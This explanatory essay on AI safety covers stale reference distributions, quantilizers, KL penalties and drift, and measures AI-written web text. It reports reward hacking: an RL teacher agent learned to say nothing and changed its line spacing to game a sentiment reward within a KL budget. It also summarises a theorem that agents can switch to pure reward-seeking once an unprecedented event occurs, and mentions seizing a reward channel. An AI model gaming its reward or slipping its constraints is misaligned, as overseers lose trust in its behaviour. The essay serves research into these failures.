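# Reference distributions going stale as deployed AI reshapes the world

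## What is a reference distribution, and what makes a situation familiar?

In AI safety, a reference distribution is a record or model of normal situations and actions that engineers compare an AI system's behaviour against. Several safety methods use one to keep a system close to what people have already done, or to circumstances they have already met, so that engineers don't have to write down everything people care about. But a reference distribution reflects the period it was drawn from, and economies, institutions and habits change, now partly because of AI systems. A reference is stale when it no longer describes the world the system acts in, or no longer indicates what is safe there.

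Suppose a mid-sized firm hands its outgoing payments to an AI assistant. Three clerks used to do this work. They matched invoices against purchase orders, phoned any supplier whose bank details had changed, held back any invoice that looked odd, and paid the rest. The firm kept records of this work, and the developer trained the assistant to handle payments the way the clerks did.

Those records give a distribution, which is a list of the things that can happen and how often each one does. Part of it covers situations. Most invoices come from regular suppliers for ordinary sums, and perhaps one in two hundred has new bank details. The rest covers what the clerks did in each situation. When an invoice had new bank details, they phoned the supplier 90 times in 100, held the invoice 9 times, and paid without checking once.

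### Where a reference comes in

The most direct use is imitation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a model that has learned to predict the clerks' next action can serve as one. The firm probably wants the assistant to do better than its clerks, so the developer then trains it with reinforcement learning, in which the assistant scores points, here for every invoice paid on time. The imitation model becomes the base policy, which is the behaviour, usually imitated from people, that the trained agent is penalised for departing from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual method for language models, which is to maximise the score minus a constant times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

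KL divergence measures how strongly one probability distribution departs from another. For actions drawn from the new policy, it is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each action is under the new policy than under the base policy. Suppose the assistant pays at once on 2 in 100 of the invoices with new bank details, where the clerks did so on 1, and phones on 89. Its divergence from the clerks is about 0.004. If it pays at once on 50, phones on 45 and holds 5, the divergence is about 1.6, roughly 400 times as much. If the base policy gives an action no probability at all, any use of that action makes the divergence infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, value the measure for this asymmetry. Simpler distances barely change when an action goes from "practically never" to "rarely".

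The developer computes this penalty on situations from the training set, so a low reading covers last year's invoices and no others. It also compares one policy with another, never a policy with the world. Engineers do speak of "reference drift", but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, uses the phrase for a model that wanders away from a fixed reference while its score climbs. Staleness runs the other way: the model can stay exactly where its developers left it while the world moves. (Not everyone keeps the reference fixed, or uses one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that several recent recipes drop the penalty, and its own recipe periodically replaces the reference with a newer snapshot of the model.)

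Detectors of unusual inputs compare situations, rather than actions, with a reference. In payments, such a detector would stop any invoice that looks unlike those from the last five years. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defines safety itself as typicality. Its system represents roughly 40,000 harmless prompts as points in a space where position reflects meaning, then flags any new prompt whose position doesn't fit with theirs. It trains on no harmful examples. On one benchmark of offensive language, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets, so the system may have succeeded partly by detecting genre.

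A reference can also be a state of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) discourages side effects by penalizing an agent for how far the world is from a baseline. One option is the inaction baseline, which is how the world would have turned out if the agent had done nothing.

### Why staying close promises safety

No firm can list everything it wants from a payments assistant. If the assistant is scored only on paying on time, its best policy is to pay every invoice as soon as it arrives, including forged ones. The developer could patch that, but would then have to patch the next failure. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) traces such failures to wishes that designers leave implicit, and uses demonstrations to supply them. For example, the firm's clerks never wrote a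 rule against draining the payroll account to settle a stationery bill early, but they never did it either, so a policy that stays close to their behavior will hardly ever do it.

Some methods set a numerical limit on how far an AI's actions can depart from a reference distribution. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions drawn from a base distribution, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of human values. If the base distribution is a record of what clerks did, for example, the record only has to contain few disasters. But *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, already cautioned that much depends on the choice of distribution.

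The reference distribution must also still describe the world, an assumption that is easy to miss. The clerks could safely release money after a reassuring phone call because a voice that sounded like the supplier's bookkeeper nearly always was the bookkeeper. That safety depended on what fraudsters could do over the phone, which the payment records don't show. If voice cloning became cheap, a model that copied the clerks exactly would have zero KL divergence from them and still send money to thieves.

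Voice cloning is a realistic example. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three quarters of cybersecurity leaders say their organisation faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites a survey of 750 American finance staff by Yooz, a software vendor, in which 48% ranked threats such as deepfakes and impersonation among their biggest emerging worries. These figures measure suspicion and worry, and one comes from a company with a commercial interest, so they are weak evidence of how often such fraud succeeds. But they suggest that finance departments no longer assume a familiar voice is genuine.

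In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut goes further and argues that the premise must eventually fail for any agent operating in the real world, because the agent may meet situations that were impossible when it was trained.

### What can change

Nonstationarity means change over time in the process that generates situations, outcomes or judgments. Each kind of change calls for a different remedy.

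New situations are the easiest unfamiliar ones to picture. For example, a supplier's software might start billing by the hour and send a thousand invoices, each for a few cents, in one morning. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift toward cases that were merely rare from a shift into a region with no earlier examples. The clerks' record has a few examples of rare cases but none of hourly billing, so the assistant has to extrapolate. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that was trained on uncluttered worktops and then finds a vase in its way. The robot's training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

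Changed outcomes are harder to notice. The invoice looks the same, such invoices are as common as before, and the phone call goes as usual, but the money ends up somewhere else. This is called concept drift, a change in what a situation or action leads to or means, even if it looks the same and is just as common. (*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most definitions count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which would include the hourly invoices too.) A monitor that watches only inputs cannot catch it. *What Changed?* (2026) shows that such detectors miss every case where only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, while detectors that watch the error rate raise alarms over concept drift when only the inputs have shifted. Finding a changed relation typically takes labelled data, according to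 *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). In the payments office, the label arrives when the real supplier calls six weeks later to ask where its money is.

Judgments can also change while the facts stay the same. Suppose the clerks always paid small suppliers on day 60. The invoices and cash flows stay the same, but the managers come to think the habit is shabby. The clerks' record then turns from a good example into a bad one, even though it contains no errors. Statisticians tend to call this concept drift as well. The example in *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) is a reader whose interests shift while the supply of news articles does not. The mathematics is the same because the "outcome" in the formula can be a bank balance or a verdict. The remedies differ, because better measurement would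 expose the cloned voices but can't settle whether day 60 is too late.

### Where the change comes from

Some changes would have happened without the assistant. For example, a new tax changes what invoices must contain, or two banks merge and half the suppliers get new account numbers in one month. The firm can watch for such events and, with luck, hear of them in advance.

The assistant itself can also change the distribution. Suppose it never phones about sums under $5,000. Suppliers in a hurry learn this and split their bills, fraudsters learn it too, and soon the distribution of invoices has a bulge just below the threshold that no clerk ever saw. This is performativity, the influence of a deployed model on the data later collected about the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. People watch a video because a recommender predicted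 they would like it and gave it a prominent spot. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers who believe the forecast fill it. Their formalism replaces the single fixed distribution of ordinary machine learning with a map from each possible model to the distribution that results from deploying it. On that view, "the normal run of invoices" is defined only for a particular deployed assistant. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performativity occurs whenever predictions concern people, which seems too strong, because a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing.

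Much of the change may come from many AI systems acting together. If thousands of firms installed similar assistants and each one found that the last permitted day was the best day to pay, suppliers would receive their month's cash in one afternoon, borrow to cover the gap, and rewrite their terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern among shopping agents. When one seller trims a price, a whole population of buyers' agents switches at once, and the seller's response becomes the next signal they all act on. The standard precedent is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume nearly eight times the previous day's. According to the more recent analyses cited in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it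 by exploiting temporary imbalances.

AI is causing this collective change, and the pace of AI deployment sets its speed. To a single firm, though, the change feels outside its control, because switching off one assistant would do almost nothing to stop it.

### Three readings of "familiar"

People who want AI systems to stay in familiar situations can mean at least three things by "familiar". A situation may be familiar because it was common in past data, because people understand the causes at work in it, or because people have an established way of handling it. When little is changing, nobody needs to choose between these meanings, since an ordinary invoice from a regular supplier is familiar in all three senses. The payments office shows how the three diverge once conditions change.

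The cloned voice passes the test of past data, because the record contains many calls just like it. It also passes the test of practice, because it fits the usual routine of ringing the supplier, getting a yes and paying. It fails only the test of causes, because the voice used to come from a bookkeeper and may now come from software.

Hourly billing is the reverse case. The records contain nothing like it, so a detector of unusual inputs would stop all thousand invoices. But the causes are simple, because each amount is a meter reading times a contract price, which the assistant can check. Barboza and colleagues state this formally. When one mechanism in a causal system changes and the mechanism producing the outcome does not, the relation between the outcome and its direct causes holds, even as looser correlations elsewhere break. There is no established practice for this case, because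 nobody has yet decided whether a person should look at bills of three cents.

Practice can also change on its own, as it has in American law on bank transfers. Under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2014), comparing a signature with a specimen is not by itself a way of securing a payment order. Under the wording from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2025), amended in 2024, the same is true of requiring that the order come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number. An emailed order from a firm's usual address is as common as before, and everyone understands how it got there, but practice no longer accepts the address as enough.

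A single legal test can judge what is normal by both a firm's own history and general practice. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a firm can be liable for a payment order it never authorised if its bank followed a "commercially reasonable" procedure in good faith. Whether the procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the orders the firm normally issues, and partly on the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. An AI assistant that pays a thousand tiny bills a day changes what the firm normally issues, and once enough firms use one, the procedures in general use may change as well.

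Base policies, KL penalties and detectors of unusual inputs all use the first reading, frequency in past data. People usually justify trusting them with the other two readings, that the clerks knew what they were doing and that the procedure was sound. A clerk who heard on the news that voices can be forged would stop relying on the phone that afternoon, but the frequencies in the record would not change.

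## What stops working when the world moves and the reference does not?

The clerks' record can stop providing protection even if it remains a perfectly accurate account of what clerks did. This loss of protection is easiest to calculate for a quantilizer, because its safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which selects from a base distribution, D. Here, D consists of the clerks' actions and how often they took each one. The quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its probability under D.

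Suppose q is 0.1. The surviving actions used to hold a tenth of the probability between them and now hold all of it, so each becomes ten times as likely. Every other action drops to zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than ten times its old share.) Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

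Now give every action a harm c(a), which is zero or more. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of probability times harm. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the sum can't have grown by more than that either:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

According to MIRI's summary, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the reference distribution D, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it picks the best-scoring action that D contains.

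The proof assumes only that harms are never negative, so nobody has to know what c is, and the bound covers the drained payroll account as well as harms that nobody at the firm has thought of. No other rule scores higher with the same guarantee. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the base's, whatever the harm turns out to be, a designer can't let any action become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, because all the harm might come from a single action. The highest-scoring rule under that cap raises the best-scoring actions to the cap and drops the rest, which makes it a quantilizer.

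Carey's version of the theorem makes its dependence on the outside world easier to see. Carey divides what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent receives as its score, and an implicit reward, which nobody wrote down. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is no worse than −k. If the implicit reward can only subtract, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. The firm can read D from its files but not k, because k depends on what the clerks' actions lead to outside the office.

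Even if the world does not change, the guarantee has gaps. If unwritten benefits can be as large as unwritten harms, the clerks' average may look fine only because the two cancel, and the quantilizer may keep the harms while discarding the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation retains a guarantee. Taylor identified another gap, which appears when decisions are repeated. Suppose a thief profits only if three instalments in a row go to a forged account, and the clerks would release each one with probability 1 in 100. All three would go through one time in a million. An assistant that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 could release each instalment with probability 1 in 10, and all three one time in a thousand. The theft could therefore become up to 1,000 times as likely, whereas quantilizing once over the whole three-step plan would have limited the increase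 to a factor of 10.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, including a pinball game in which a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01. Each task used the same simulated physics for the demonstrations and the tests, so k could not change between them.

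### Voice cloning moves the bound

In the payments office, k can change. Suppose the firm settles 2,000 requests a year by phone, and thieves get through on 1 in 10,000 under the clerks' practice. With q = 0.1, the assistant's fraud rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Then voice cloning becomes cheap, and the same practice, followed exactly, lets thieves through on 1 in 200.

| | Fraud under the clerks' practice | Upper bound at q = 0.1 | KL divergence from the clerks: exact copy | KL divergence from the clerks: quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
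|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap voice cloning | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | at most 2.3 |
| After | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 0 | at most 2.3 |

The worst case has gone from 2 frauds a year to 100. An engineer who watches only the distance from the clerks won't see this increase. The quantilizer's distance can't exceed the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, in either year.

The inequality still holds after voice cloning, but the last year's frequencies on its right-hand side must be multiplied by today's harms. If a firm calculated "1 in 1,000" before the change and left it in its risk file, that figure would now be wrong by a factor of 50.

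The assistant would come near the worst case only if it favoured exactly the payments that thieves exploit. That is plausible, since its score rewards prompt payment and thieves also want the money released promptly. In practice the rate would probably lie between the clerks' 1 in 200 and the ceiling of 1 in 20.

Raising q to make the assistant more cautious can't restore the old limit. To get from a base rate of 1 in 200 back to 1 in 1,000, the firm would need 1/q to be one fifth, so q would have to be 5. But q is a fraction of the available actions and can't exceed 1. Even at q = 1, where the assistant does exactly what the clerks did, fraud runs at five times the old limit.

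The reference also prevents the assistant from using the remedy. Suppose banks respond to cloned voices with an app in which suppliers cryptographically sign any change of account details. The clerks never used the app, so D gives it zero probability, and a quantilizer never picks such an action. There is a sound reason to exclude undemonstrated actions, since Carey proves that the demonstrations put no limit on how bad one could be. But after the world has changed, the excluded actions may include the only safe one.

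Part of the original case for quantilizers also depends on what people found strange at the time. An agent that settles for "good enough" might build or hire a maximiser, since that would certainly achieve good enough. MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. That holds for a record made before offices had AI agents. But if clerks now hand awkward jobs to an AI agent several times a day, a fresh record will show delegation as routine, and the firm will lose that protection by updating its reference.

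Picking from the clerks' actions keeps the world familiar only if the quantilizer's own actions are the main thing that could make it unfamiliar. That would be true if the quantilizer were the only powerful AI system and nothing else could push events far enough from normal to matter. It isn't true of a payments assistant that shares the world with voice-cloning software, other firms' assistants and thieves with assistants of their own, even if it behaves modestly itself.

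### How an imitator handles the unprecedented

The invoices and the phone calls looked the same after voice cloning as before. Visibly new events expose a different weakness, in how developers learn a base policy from data.

Nobody has the clerks' true policy written down, so the developer uses a KL penalty to tie the assistant to a model that predicts the clerks. Cohen and colleagues start from the gap between the model and the clerks. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the assistant can be close to a model that is close to the clerks without being close to the clerks itself. Suppose the clerks would never pay an invoice in gift cards, and the model gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model is still an excellent predictor, and the clerks' divergence from it is about 0.001. An assistant that pays in gift cards once in 1,000 invoices matches the model perfectly,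 with a divergence of zero, but its divergence from the clerks is infinite.

Training doesn't close this gap, because it penalises the model heavily for missing things the clerks did and only slightly for adding things they didn't. In ordinary situations, thousands of examples keep the additions small, but where there are no examples, a good predictor has to spread probability over many possible actions.

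Cohen and colleagues study this for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the clerks behave, each written as a program. Before seeing any data, it weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the record, and its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but theorists use it to represent a predictor that makes the best possible use of its evidence.

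The theorem needs a measure of simplicity, and K(x) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Suppose an event E happens for the first time at some moment in the agent's life. Then for any target score v below the best achievable, there is a policy that scores more than v, and whose KL divergence from the imitator, up to a constant factor that depends on the unit, is less than

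d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ)

U is the utility function the agent maximises. For an agent that adds up its rewards, K(U) is tiny, because "add up the rewards" is a very short program. K(E) is the length of the shortest description of the new event. In the last term, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The construction needs the product of v and ξ to determine when to stop searching for a good enough policy. We can choose v freely to make this product simple, though this may lower the score. The constant d covers the fixed machinery, which is a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. It doesn't depend on the event, when it happens or how long the agent will go on acting.

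The left-hand side is a total over the rest of the agent's life, given the least favourable observations it could meet. A fixed and possibly small total is therefore enough to allow near-perfect reward-seeking for that whole time.

### Why more data does not help

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the clerks with a twin. For the hypothesis "they phone the supplier when bank details change," the twin could be "they phone the supplier when bank details change, until the first invoice arrives from a company with no human staff, and from then on they do whatever earns the most reward." The twin is a slightly longer program, so it starts with less weight. But the two make identical predictions until that invoice arrives, so no earlier entry in the record can change their relative weights.

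Suppose the extra clause takes 20 bits (an invented figure, since real lengths depend on the programming language). The twins then hold at least one part in 2²⁰, roughly one in a million, of the imitator's total weight on the day the strange invoice comes in. The imitator therefore gives at least that probability to an agent switching to pure reward-seeking that day. The switch adds a one-time penalty of at most the natural logarithm of a million, about 14. After that, the imitator's forecasts shift to match the new behaviour, and continuing it adds almost no further penalty.

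The divergences in the payments office are small compared with a budget of 14, but they add up. The assistant that paid at once slightly too often diverged by only 0.004 per invoice, which comes to 14 over 3,500 invoices. An agent can also imitate the clerks perfectly, which uses none of the budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then use all of it.

The bound does not depend on the size of the training set. Ten times as many invoices would make the imitator better at invoices but would not change the twins' share after a new event. More data helps only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by asking the reader to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one in the second month of life.

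They also prove that this indirect help is almost worthless. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even log log log t, which is only about 1.2 when t is a trillion, eventually exceeds it. The proof treats reaching time T as an event that has never happened before. Some enormous values of T have very short descriptions, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, so however long the record is, some simple event has yet to happen for the first time.

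In theory, a new date alone is enough to make a network behave differently, but a real neural network is unlikely to respond to a round number on the calendar. A fast-moving economy matters because it supplies events that are easy to describe and differ from the past in ways a network will detect, such as the first month in which most invoices come from software negotiating with software. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that appear in none of them.

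Switching the limit to total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the base is a perfect copy of the people it imitates. When the reward is faulty, those are the actions the limit was supposed to restrain.

### What the theorem assumes

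The imitator in the theorem is an ideal that nobody can build. It stands for very careful, open-minded reasoning, so better prediction will not remove a flaw that remains even in the ideal. The flaw may even get worse as models come closer to the ideal. Today's models may be too crude to represent clever twins, in which case the flaw may not affect them yet.

The theorem also doesn't show whether high reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from an argument in earlier work that a capable agent rewarded through some channel in the world has reason to seize that channel. If the firm's score captured everything the firm cared about, it would welcome a policy that abandoned the clerks' habits to maximise the score.

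Finally, the theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A perfect optimiser would find one if every near-maximal policy is dangerous and at least one fits within the budget, because the best policy within the budget would score at least as well. Actual reinforcement learning searches by trial and error, and it may never find a policy that behaves quietly for years and then changes its behaviour. How far the result applies to a particular system depends on how good its search is.

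### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether something like this happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines, and the agent being trained wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. The reference was also Mixtral, used to predict what a teacher would plausibly write. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write.

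The usual method applies a fixed penalty per unit of divergence, but the researchers couldn't get this to work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent learned nothing. They instead built a hard limit into each agent's network, capping its total divergence over one conversation at 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for three agents and 10 nats for four. They discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

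With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the sentiment model rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so further empty turns used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which used some of the budget once but fit more turns, and so more rewards, into each conversation. A budget of 10 was too small for the change of spacing or complete silence, but the agent used almost all of it to get as close as possible.

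The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the budget-20 agent in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the budget-10 agent in 84.7%. The budget-20 agent, which had the looser budget, was also the worse teacher of the two agents, with the budget-10 agent winning 82.3% of their direct comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo judged Mixtral more complex and unpredictable than the budget-20 agent in 96% of pairs.

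A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference produces once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000). Cohen and colleagues don't believe that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Their estimate is a guess, though a fairly safe one. If they're right, the agent's behaviour differs more from that of people than from that of the model trained to imitate them, and the penalty doesn't measure the extra difference.

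They then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budgets, which lowered the average divergence per token. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same at a budget of 10 and rose at a budget of 20, because more of the conversation now came after the switch. Developers who monitor divergence per token would have read the drop as an improvement in the teacher's behavior.

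The experiment confirms one part of the argument, that a predictor leaves some probability on simple behaviour people wouldn't show, and reinforcement learning makes that behaviour the norm. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal for this reward. The experiment also included no unprecedented event, yet the agent still derailed an ordinary conversation, which suggests that novelty makes the weakness worse but is not its only source.

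### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." Their imitator ranks hypotheses by plausibility given the record and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns, rather than an average over all hypotheses.

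On the morning the thousand tiny hourly bills arrive, the imitator might have two remaining hypotheses about what the clerks would do. Under the first, they would phone about such a bill 90% of the time, hold it 9% of the time and pay it 1% of the time. Under the second, they would phone 20% of the time, hold it 10% and pay it 70%. The imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities: 20% for phoning, 9% for holding and 1% for paying. These add up to 30%, so the other 70% of the time it stops and asks a person.

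If the true description of the clerks is among the survivors, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerks would. An assistant within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the clerks, and it cannot do anything they would never do. If the true description was among the hypotheses at the start, designers can make the probability that it survives forever as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough α.

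The drawback is that the imitator interrupts people with questions. In earlier work on this imitator, Cohen and two co-authors proved that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the cubes over all time, the total is finite, so the probability of asking must fall toward zero. But the total can still be large. If it were 100, an imitator could ask about one decision in ten for 100,000 decisions. The imitator asks when its surviving hypotheses disagree, which happens when something new turns up. A few answers would probably settle how to treat hourly bills, but if a new kind of bill appeared every week, the questions would start again every week, and the people answering might know no more than the assistant. Waiting for answers also makes the assistant slower than one that doesn't wait, which puts a careful firm at a disadvantage just when the world is changing.

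Nobody has built this imitator. The exact version, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed. The obvious approximation is a panel of several models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the panel covers every hypothesis that matters. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour gives up some of what a superhuman system could achieve.

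The remedy does nothing against cloned voices. It detects uncertainty about what the clerks would have done, and their record leaves none. All the plausible hypotheses predict that the clerks would ring the supplier, hear a familiar voice and pay, so the imitator finds no disagreement and has no reason to ask.

### When dollars stop being worth anything

Learning what people want, instead of what they did, seems to avoid this problem. An assistant that knew the firm wanted its money to reach its suppliers would see no value in a phone call that no longer provided reassurance. The ambitious version is to learn everything a person ultimately cares about. The modest version, narrow value learning, is to learn what someone is currently trying to do and the means they rely on, such as having money or keeping control of their own machines.

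Those means can go stale too. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, values US dollars because they buy things, and would stop valuing them if they didn't. He asked the alignment researcher Rohin Shah how a system that had learned to value dollars on his behalf would know if they stopped buying things. Shah replied that by default it wouldn't, and that someone would have to actively work to keep the system in line with what its user wants. He knew of no literature on how to do this.

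Dai illustrated the problem with a currency collapse. If the dollar lost most of its value overnight, the assistant might sell everything else its owner had to buy more dollars. Dai asked whether the owner would have to foresee this and supply new training data in time. If the assistant was instead supposed to notice the collapse itself and ask the owner, Dai wanted to know what it would do while the owner was asleep.

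Shah thought it quite possible that the system could work out when it needed more data. More importantly, Shah pictured priorities shifting slightly, rather than reversing so suddenly that following yesterday's goals would be a catastrophe. The system would eventually have to catch up or its errors would compound, but until then it could carry on as before and, where unsure, keep its owner's options open.

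Dai doubted that a narrow learner could do even that. Dai argued that a system that has learned the values of different options as a list of separate facts, without knowing what the options are ultimately for, would find it very hard to tell which are worth keeping. Dai compared the list to a large multiplication table, which is trivial for anyone who understands multiplication but a mass of arbitrary entries for anyone who doesn't. Shah answered that the system would have some idea of people's deeper aims, such as staying alive and being happy rather than suffering, without having to turn that idea into something to maximise. This concedes a good deal to Dai, because a narrow learner would then need part of what the ambitious one was meant to supply.

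Shah labelled most of this as speculation, and much of it depends on the expectation that change will be gradual. The longer it takes to learn of a mistake, the more gradual the change must be. The payments firm takes about six weeks to learn of one. At 2,000 phoned requests a year, it will have handled about 230 more by then, and at the invented fraud rates above, it will have lost money on between one and twelve of them.

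## How far has AI already changed the data and signals that references are drawn from?

Shah's reply to Dai assumed that change would be gradual. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have measured how much AI has changed several sources of references, including web pages, everyday speech, paid survey answers, job applications and economic statistics. Some have hardly changed, but at least one has lost most of its meaning.

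### Web pages

Language models learn largely from web pages, so a base policy built on one reflects whatever the web contains. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. They scored all 490,000 pages with Open Pangram, a detector that gives 0 to fully human text and 1 to fully AI-generated text. They counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes human writing that AI had substantially edited.

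In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. The growth has been very uneven across types of site:

| Share of pages flagged | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| July–December 2022 | 1.07% | 0.63% | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| January–June 2024 | 3.76% | 2.00% | 1.70% | 1.42% |
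| January–June 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

The 2021 figures provide a check on the detector. Almost nobody was publishing chatbot prose that year, so nearly all the flagged pages must be false alarms, at a rate of about 1 in 100 pages on .com sites. Correcting for these lowers the latest .com figure only slightly, from 9.35% to a little over 8%, but the correction matters much more for .edu and .gov sites. The .gov figures for early 2024 and early 2026 come from about five flagged pages each, and a detector with this error rate could flag five government pages out of 669 even if people had written all of them.

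As a further check, the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through the same company's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61. The verdict on any single page is therefore uncertain, but the overall shares of pages flagged were fairly close, and both detectors showed the same increase.

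The 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read. These pages aren't a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure with a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They found that AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, compared with none before ChatGPT. They drew 33 monthly samples of newly archived pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each page if it had at least 100 words.

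The match is only limited confirmation, because both teams used detectors from one company, Pangram, and a flaw in its method would distort both results. Dolezal and colleagues did test three rival detectors first and found two of them unreliable. The figures also cover different periods. The 35% from Dolezal and colleagues is the rate for sites that were new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's figure is an average over everything dated between December 2022 and July 2026. If the rate has kept rising, it was probably well above Pew's average by the summer of 2026.

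### New text and all text

Pew's 10% and 35% are consistent because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. If undated pages resembled dated ones, a little over a quarter of the July 2026 sample would be newer. The payments firm could see the same effect in its own files. If its record covered five years and the assistant had replaced the clerks six months ago, the assistant would have made 10% of all the recorded decisions but every one from the past six months.

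The relevant share depends on how a developer builds the reference. Training on a whole web archive gives a mixture close to the 10%, while describing the world as it is now requires favouring recent pages, which gives 35% or more. The first share also rises gradually toward the second as new pages are added to the archive.

It is getting hard to draw a reference from the open web that is both recent and almost entirely human-written. Using only text from before November 2022 would exclude nearly all AI text, but a model trained on it would have no information about the frauds, laws and prices of the past four years. Keeping only .edu and .gov pages is another option, but universities and government offices write about a narrow part of life.

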